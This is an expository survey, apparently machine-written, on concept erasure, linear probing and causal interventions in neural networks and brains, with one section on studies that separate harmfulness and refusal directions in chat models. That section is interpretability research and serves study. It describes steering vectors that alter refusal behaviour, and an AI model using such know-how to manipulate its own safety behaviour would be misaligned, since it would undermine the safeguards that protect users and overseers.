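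Ravfogel and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that removal can work on the whole dataset but fail within a subgroup. Suppose that, on some unit, female nurses average 1 higher than male nurses, and female surgeons average 1 lower than male surgeons. If the two professions are equally common and each is half women, the overall averages for women and men are equal, but a probe trained only on nurses still detects gender.

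In a dataset of short biographies, they therefore trained each round's classifier on a single profession. With 300 classifiers on BERT, accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. Belrose and colleagues' formula lowered it only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent on the same kind of data, but the formula equalized just the overall averages, which is easier.

### What equal averages leave behind

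In the worked example, the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, so removing the difference between their averages gives them the same distribution, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. Real classes usually also differ in their spread or shape, or in how units vary together, and nonlinear probes can use those differences. For example, after Haghighatkhah and colleagues equalized the averages, a nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with 81.6 percent accuracy.

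The failure of one nonlinear probe does not show that the category is gone. Ravfogel and colleagues note that after INLP, the kind of nonlinear classifier used in the 2019 study fell to chance, while their small neural network recovered gender from the same embeddings 85 percent of the time.

In Case C, where the response is (10s, a, a·c), the class averages coincide, so LEACE changes nothing. An ordinary projection could still remove c by deleting the third coordinate, since s and a carry no information about c. But that coordinate is hard to find because the class averages don't differ along it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for projections that defeat nonlinear probes, partly because more flexible erasers may damage unrelated information. They describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

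Another approach adds nonlinear features, such as products of units, and then removes the category linearly from the enlarged representation. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this only stops linear classifiers applied to those features, so a classifier that computes something further from them may still recover the category. They report that nonlinear classifiers could partly recover the category after every earlier nonlinear method they tested, including methods that retrain the language model.

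Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains a series of networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the category are independent. Because Obliviator works gradually, they can track how much other content is lost at each step. Less was lost in more capable language models, which they attribute to a cleaner separation between categories in those models.

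Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, worked out when erasure can be complete without any unnecessary loss. They train one network to turn a representation X into an erased version Z, and a second to rebuild X from Z and the category C. Suppose Z is independent of C and the reconstruction is perfect. Then

I(X; Z) = H(Z) = H(Z | C) = H(X | C)

The first equality holds because X determines Z, the second because Z is independent of C, and the third because X and Z determine each other once C is known. So Z keeps all the information in X beyond the category, and no other function of X that is independent of C can keep more. In Case C, Z could be the pair (s, a), since c and a together restore the deleted coordinate a·c.

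This works only if the other content is independent of the category. If profession and gender are correlated, no method can remove all information about gender and keep all information about profession. The guarantee also holds only for a Z that meets both conditions exactly, which training on a finite dataset may not produce. Because a representation could contain the category in encrypted form, Belrose and colleagues doubt that any practical method can stop every nonlinear reader without damaging other content, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

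A flexible eraser, such as a network that reshapes the whole representation, can make a category unreadable wherever it was, so its success doesn't show that the category was in any particular subspace. To test that claim, the analyst needs to remove the proposed subspace and leave everything else unchanged.

### Defining a subspace by its information

Removing exactly the right subspace can still leave information about the category in correlated content. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, illustrate this with a language model whose representation has one coordinate for a verb's number (singular or plural) and another for the verb itself. The model produces "goes" 70 percent of the time and "walk" the other 30 percent. After removing the number coordinate, an analyst can still infer the number from the verb, so all 0.88 bits of information about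 number remain. An analyst who required zero remaining information would reject the correct subspace and have to delete the verb as well.

Guerner and colleagues break the correlation artificially. They split each representation into the part inside the proposed subspace and the rest, then combine the inside part of one representation with the rest of another chosen at random. The model's own next-word probabilities for these combinations show what each part contributes. A good subspace meets four criteria:

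- Erasure: the rest contains no information about the category.
- Encapsulation: the subspace contains all of it.
- Stability: the rest keeps the other information about the next word.
- Containment: the subspace contains none of that other information.

They applied these criteria to one-dimensional subspaces that LEACE found in versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, for verb number, French grammatical gender and several kinds of opinion in restaurant reviews. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the averages were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation and 0.77 for containment. For verb number in the larger GPT-2 model, erasure was 0.78, encapsulation 0.52 and stability 1.00. Erasing that one direction therefore removed most of the information about number without affecting other information about the next word, but the direction alone carried only about half as much information about number as the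 full representation.

The imperfect scores could mean that correlations in the training data led LEACE to a slightly wrong direction, or that the models encode part of the category nonlinearly. Guerner and colleagues could not tell which. The scores also depend on the model's output step, so they can miss information that a separate probe would find.

### Speakers and phones

The speech models from the first section passed a removal test much more convincingly than the debiased word embeddings did. Liu and colleagues found that the inner products between speaker directions and their best-matching phone directions averaged 0.13 and were at most 0.26. These values are weak evidence by themselves, because the best match among 39 random directions in the model's 512 dimensions would average about 0.11. The separation is also imperfect, since two of the leading directions of the combined speaker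 and phone averages resembled both speaker and phone directions.

They then removed all 40 speaker directions and trained new linear classifiers on single frames:

| Model | Speaker error, before | After | Phone error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | 0.45% | 82.30% | 25.18% | 25.37% |
| CPC-small | 10.21% | 84.69% | 36.47% | 37.20% |
| APC | 15.47% | 85.47% | 36.29% | 36.75% |

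Removing the speaker directions made speakers very hard to identify, while phone errors rose by less than one percentage point. In another test, the team checked whether a short sequence of phones was closer to the same sequence from a different speaker than to a slightly different sequence. The error rate for CPC-big fell from 4.11 to 3.77 percent after the removal, so distances between responses reflected phones better than before.

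Some speaker information remained. The classifier's error was 82.30 percent, whereas guessing among 40 speakers would give about 97.5 percent, so it was still right about seven times as often as chance. Removing every direction in which the speaker averages differ should reduce a linear classifier to chance, so either the averages did not quite coincide on the training frames or training stopped before the classifier reached the best solution.

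The analysis also estimated the speaker directions from the same recordings it used for testing. A stricter version estimated them from 251 other speakers and removed 57 directions from CPC-big. The speaker error then rose only to 65.52 percent, so the classifier still identified about a third of the frames correctly. Much of the speaker subspace therefore generalizes to new voices, but a substantial part does not. Removing more directions helped little, because the later ones appeared to fit the particular training speakers.

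Two further controls would strengthen the case. Removing 40 random directions would show how much phone information remains after any removal of this size, and removing the phone directions would show whether speaker information remains.

Mohamed and colleagues used removal to measure orthogonality. They removed the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the one that accounts for the most variance, and recorded how much of the variance among the phone averages remained. The more variance remained, the more orthogonal the speaker and phone subspaces were. All six trained models scored high. The high dimension of the space can't explain this result by itself, because in an untrained version of CPC-big, the two leading speaker directions were strongly aligned with the two leading phone directions. An untrained HuBERT, another speech model, did score fairly high in its last layers, but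 lower than the trained models.

Layers with more orthogonal subspaces also had more accurate phone probes. The rank correlation was between 0.54 and 0.78 in five of the models, and 1.0 in CPC-big, which has only a few layers. The isotropy of the phone averages, meaning how evenly their variance is spread over different directions, predicted phone accuracy better than orthogonality did. Its correlation with phone accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.90 within the trained models. Across all the data, it was 0.94, compared with 0.54 for orthogonality.

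A plausible reason is that a linear probe can compensate for overlap with the speaker directions but has more trouble when the phone averages are crowded along a few directions. These are correlations across layers, so they can't show whether either property causes the higher accuracy. For speakers, orthogonality did not significantly predict accuracy within any single model.

In March 2026, Choi and colleagues extended the idea from speakers to the positions of phones, but they used angles and vector arithmetic instead of removal. In the arithmetic test, they subtracted the response to one phone from the response to another, added the difference to the response to a third, and checked whether the result resembled the response to the expected fourth phone. This worked for the current phone and its immediate neighbors, but the success rate was near zero for phones two positions away.

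Yet the directions for those distant phones were still there, though shorter. They had the same pattern of similarities among phonetic features as the directions for the current phone, and they were nearly orthogonal to the directions for other positions. Choi and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic test probably underestimates how much context a frame contains, because the frame's many other components make the result noisy. A removal test could check this by deleting the directions for the phone two positions back, then training new probes for that phone and for the current one.

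## Testing whether the system uses the category

Erasing a subspace shows whether a category is still readable without it, but a readable category may have no influence on what the system does. To test for influence, an analyst has to find which directions drive the output, then change the category's directions and see whether the output changes.

### The null space of a readout

Suppose the next stage computes its outputs as y = Wx, where each row of W contains the weights for one output. The null space of W is the set of changes v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a change to x doesn't change the outputs, because W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx. With d units and m independent outputs, the null space has d − m dimensions, so in a system with many units and few outputs, activity can vary in many ways without affecting those outputs.

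For example, suppose two neurons drive a muscle with weights (1, 1). Firing rates of (10, 10) and (15, 5) both give the muscle 20, so the difference between them, (5, −5), is in the null space. Changing a category with encoding direction δ shifts the average output by Wδ, where W is the matrix of output weights. Comparing W with a probe's weights can't replace this calculation, because the probe's weights may point in a different direction from δ.

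A change in the null space of one readout can still affect another readout, or the same readout later. A second muscle with weights (1, 0) would receive 10 in one state and 15 in the other. If the second neuron's rate halves by the next time step while the first neuron's stays the same, the two states become (10, 5) and (15, 2.5), and the first muscle then receives 15 or 17.5. If a matrix A turns each state into the next, a change v leaves the first muscle's input the same at every step only if Wv, WAv, WA²v and so on are all zero. Similarly, a direction in the null space of a language model's final output map can still affect later layers, which may convert it into one that the map uses.

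### Preparing a movement without making it

The best-known example comes from motor cortex. When a monkey knows where to reach but has to wait for a signal, neurons that help drive the muscles become active while the muscles stay quiet. In a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014), Lebedev (2017) describes what had been the standard explanation, that this activity is a weaker version of movement activity, below the threshold for moving. Kaufman and colleagues found instead that the changes during preparation cancel out at the readout, like the (5, −5) above. They also found evidence of the same mechanism between premotor and primary motor cortex.

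Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another during reaches to eight targets. They compared 300 milliseconds of preparation with 300 milliseconds around the start of the movement. The similarity between two neurons' responses during preparation explained only about 10 percent of the variance in the similarity between their responses during movement. Few neurons were active in just one period, so separate groups of neurons don't explain the change.

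The ten leading components from each period captured very little of the other period's variance. The alignment index was close to zero, and lower than for random subspaces drawn from the covariance of the data. Pure noise could also produce a low index, as with the hippocampal maps, but here a linear transformation accounted for how preparatory activity turned into movement activity, which would not be possible if the activity were noise.

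Kaufman and colleagues interpreted preparatory activity as staying within the movement subspace while avoiding the few dimensions that drive the muscles, but Elsayed and colleagues found that it lies almost entirely outside that subspace. Elsayed's group also simulated four existing models, three of which keep preparatory activity in a null space, and none of them predicted this.

Activity in a null space can still affect later output. Churchland, in *Motor Networks*, describes inputs that change activity in motor cortex without immediately changing its output, but that could make later output easier, for instance when an animal corrects or cancels a movement. In the simulations in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity settles in the null space because the model requires the state that starts the movement to be there. Early in preparation, the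 activity moves outside that space, and the simulated hand drifts unless the model also penalizes premature movement or has some other gating mechanism.

### How strong the evidence from the brain is

In most of these experiments, the researchers had to estimate the readout, and the estimate can produce the result by itself. Suppose an analyst fits muscle activity to neural activity recorded during movement, using the smallest weights that fit. Those weights lie entirely within the movement subspace, so activity orthogonal to that subspace falls in the fitted null space whether or not the real muscles would respond to it. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* defines movement dimensions by their similarity to activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and null dimensions as those orthogonal to them, so its null space also depends on a correlation.

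In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) review many reports of orthogonal subspaces and conclude that there is still no direct evidence that the brain processes or communicates information through orthogonal linear decoders. They also see no prior reason to assume that higher brain areas rely on the linear decoders experimenters use.

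The null-space explanation may not hold for eye movements. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a frontal area that helps the eyes follow a moving target. Preparatory changes in firing rate there predicted the movement, which they count as evidence against the null-space explanation. The population activity also reorganized only partially between preparation and movement. They propose that the area sets a gain, a factor that multiplies the visual motion signal. Doubling the gain has no effect while the target is still, because the motion signal is zero, but doubles the response once the target moves. Preparatory activity could then be strong without causing movement, even if it were not orthogonal to the activity during movement.

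A direct test would stimulate patterns inside and outside a proposed null space and compare the effects. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* used light to activate chosen groups of neurons in mouse visual cortex while recording from surrounding areas. A decoder trained only on responses to real images could classify the patterns that this stimulation evoked. The experiment shows that the necessary kind of stimulation is becoming possible, though it did not test null spaces.

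### When a new probe works and the old readout fails

Suppose a layer's response is (c, noise), where c is the category, and the next stage reads only the first coordinate. Rotating the response by 90° gives (−noise, c). A newly trained probe with its weight on the second coordinate still recovers c perfectly, but the next stage now receives only noise. In general, if a rotation Q turns x into Qx, a probe with weights Qw gives the same score on Qx as w gave on x. Rotations don't affect CKA either, so neither test would show that the next stage had stopped working.

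Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *RST*, showed this in variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and rebuild the image from it. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes and 100 narrow ones. The team fixed a readout's weights before training, then trained the network so that the readout could identify the classes. After training, the readout identified the broad class 43.84 percent of the time and the narrow class 33.58 percent of the time.

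When Zhang and colleagues rotated the parts of the code that the readout uses, the accuracies fell to 4.81 and 1.00 percent, close to the 5 and 1 percent expected from guessing. Rotating the readout in the same way restored the original accuracies. They describe this as an algebraic check and don't claim that ordinary training rotates codes exactly.

Their other experiments show a similar problem without an artificial rotation. Networks that learned their own readouts reached 36.57 and 21.88 percent accuracy. When the team used one network's readout on the code of another network trained from a different random start, accuracy fell to 5.20 and 0.94 percent. Applying the best rotation between the two codes raised accuracy to 28.88 and 16.59 percent, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 35.70 and 21.17 percent. The networks held much the same information in different coordinates, and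 a rotation accounted for most but not all of the difference.

These results concern class readouts. They don't show whether the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the image uses the class information.

### When a probe knows better than the model

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared language models' answers with what probes could read from the models' states. They trained two linear probes on the state recorded just before the model answered. The "knowledge" probe predicted the correct option, and the "prediction" probe predicted the option the model would choose.

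They then corrected the state so that the prediction probe's scores matched the knowledge probe's. For a single probe with weights w and a target score t, the smallest change that achieves this is

h′ = h + w (t − w·h) / ‖w‖²

For example, if h = (1, 3) and w = (2, 0), the score is 2. To reach a target of −4, the formula moves the state to (−2, 3) and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. The full method does this for all the options together, at every step as the model writes its answer.

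| Benchmark | Model | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy after correction at six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| BBQ-Age | Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
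| GSM8k | Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 50.3% | 49.2% |

On four of the five benchmarks that mainly test factual knowledge, the probe and the model were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The large gaps occurred on tests of truthfulness and bias, where a probe may benefit from learning how the benchmark works. In about half of the BBQ questions, for example, the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option only 13 to 27 percent of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38 to 51 percent of the time. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels can learn that this option is often right, information the model was not given, so some of the "knowledge" the probe appears to find may come from the labels.

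The average principal angle between the two probes' subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and nearly 90° in the later ones, compared with 88.7° for random subspaces. These angles are between the directions the probes read, so they don't show that the correct answer and the chosen answer are encoded orthogonally. Without a noise ceiling, such as the angle between two knowledge probes trained on separate halves of the questions, we also can't rule out that some of the separation is estimation error. When Park and colleagues projected the states onto the two subspaces, the CKA between the projections was 0.4 to 0.8, well above the random level of at most about 0.2, so the two signals are related.

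Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more often when the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, and only Llama's was statistically significant. However, some correlation is expected. The prediction probe usually reproduces the model's choice, so the disagreement mostly measures how often the two probes give different answers, and probes that give the same answers tend to have similar weights.

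The correction shows that the directions of the prediction probe influence the answer. It also raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA questions without options, from 41.7 to 44.2 percent. But it does not show that the model itself uses the knowledge directions. The method calculates the knowledge probe's scores outside the model and writes them into the prediction subspace. Scores from any other accurate classifier could have raised accuracy in the same way. Testing whether the model uses the knowledge directions would require changing them while leaving the prediction subspace alone.

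### Harmfulness and refusal

Language models usually refuse harmful requests, so the categories "harmful" and "refused" nearly coincide. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, computed two average states in each of three chat models, one for refused harmful requests and one for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average the model's states resembled when it refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one.

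The mismatched cases mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 only in later layers. A model can therefore refuse a request even when its state at the end of that request groups with those for harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average states of harmful and harmless requests at the earlier token, and the refusal direction as the difference between the average states of refused and accepted requests at the later token. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. That is well below the average of 0.57 between the refusal direction and the states of refused requests, but still about six standard deviations above chance for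 random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions. The two directions also come from different tokens, and a single category can have different directions at different positions, as phones do in speech models. The cosine alone therefore can't establish that the model treats harmfulness and refusal as separate categories.

Adding either direction to the states of harmless requests made the models refuse some of them. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 percent with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction, each at its best layer. Refusal rates alone would have made the two directions look interchangeable.

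The team therefore designed a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction shifted its answers toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". So the harmfulness direction can't work merely by making refusal words more likely, since that would have favored "No".

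The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is a typical word of refusal. The direction could push the model toward that word even if it also changed the model's judgment of the request. Using two answer words unrelated to refusal, such as the names of colors, would separate these effects.

### Does an unused category count as represented?

So far, "representation" has meant the numbers with which a system responds. Philosophers and neuroscientists also ask when those numbers represent something in a stronger sense. On one view, they represent a category if it can be reliably decoded from them. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a stricter view, which they credit to Cao. On this view, changing the activity must also change behavior in the way its content would lead us to expect. For example, if a pattern represents a stimulus, reactivating the pattern should produce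 the response to that stimulus even when the stimulus is absent. They also cite warnings that inferring a system's information content from decoding can be logically invalid, and note that some neuroscientists reject talk of representation altogether.

The two views disagree about a category that can be decoded but is not used. In Case B, the response is (10s, c, noise). Suppose the next stage outputs only the sign of the first coordinate. A probe recovers c every time, but replacing c with its opposite never changes the output. The system represents c if decodability is sufficient, but not if c must affect the output.

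The argument for decodability is that c is available to the next stage, which could start using it after a change to a single weight. That would be impossible in Case D, where c is absent. But a strong enough probe could recover any category that the text determines, even from an untrained language model, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. It would be odd to say that a network with random weights represents sarcasm. Allowing only linear probes excludes many such cases, but not the unused c.

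Requiring a causal effect excludes them all, but the result then depends on which output the analyst measures and when. Preparatory activity in motor cortex has no effect on the muscles during the delay, yet it would pass the test if changing it altered the later movement. The test can also miss a category that is stored in several copies. If the next stage takes a majority vote among three identical copies of c, changing one copy has no effect, but changing two does. With homomorphic encryption, the system uses the category but fails a criterion that also requires decodability.

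The disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, and an analyst can avoid it by reporting separately which probes can decode the category and which outputs change when it changes. Both kinds of evidence exist for the harmfulness direction in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The correct answers in the multiple-choice study are decodable, but their effect on the model's own answer is untested.

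### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention may push activity outside its normal range and trigger effects that the category never has in ordinary use. In Case B, c is always +1 or −1. Suppose a later unit responds with max(0, x₂ − 5), where x₂ is the second coordinate. The unit outputs 0 for both values of c, so it never uses the category. But if an analyst adds 10 to x₂, the unit outputs 4 or 6 depending on c, which makes c look influential.

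Moving the state along a probe's weights makes this problem more likely, because those weights tend to point in directions where activity normally varies little. In the earlier example of two units with shared noise, the standard deviation within a class is about 1.0 along the reading direction and 3.2 along the encoding direction, so a push of length 5 is far more unusual along the reading direction. The multiple-choice correction moves states along the prediction probe's weights, so even the smallest change that satisfies its formula may produce an unnatural state. The harmfulness experiment used differences between averages, which follow the encoding direction, but it took them from one token and added them to every token of the request.

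Copying values from real inputs keeps each part of the state within its normal range, though the combination of parts may never occur naturally. Zhang and colleagues did this by taking two images and swapping the part of their codes that carries the broad class. The fixed readout then gave the broad class of the image that had supplied the part, with its usual accuracy of 43.84 percent, while the narrow-class readout was unaffected.

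*Constraints on neural redundancy* gives a reason to expect such problems in the brain. The researchers set the readout for the monkeys' cursor themselves, so they knew its null space exactly. They found that activity in the two dimensions that moved the cursor predicted the distribution of null-space activity well. An experimenter who shifted the null-space activity while holding those two dimensions fixed could therefore create patterns that the animal's brain rarely or never produces.

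An intervention on the category can also change content correlated with it. Suppose c and s agree for 90 percent of inputs in Case B. The difference between the averages for c = +1 and c = −1 is then (16, 2, 0), because most inputs with c = +1 also have s = +1. Adding this difference to an input with s = −1 and c = −1 moves the first coordinate from −10 to +6. A next stage that uses only the sign of that coordinate would change its answer, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it uses c. With balanced data, the difference is (0, 2, 0) and the answer stays the same.

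Random directions of the same length, which Sahoo and colleagues used in their study of task format, help show whether any intervention of that size would change the output. They can't detect correlated content, because a random direction is unlikely to contain much of s. To detect it, the analyst has to check that probes for the other properties give the same scores before and after the intervention.
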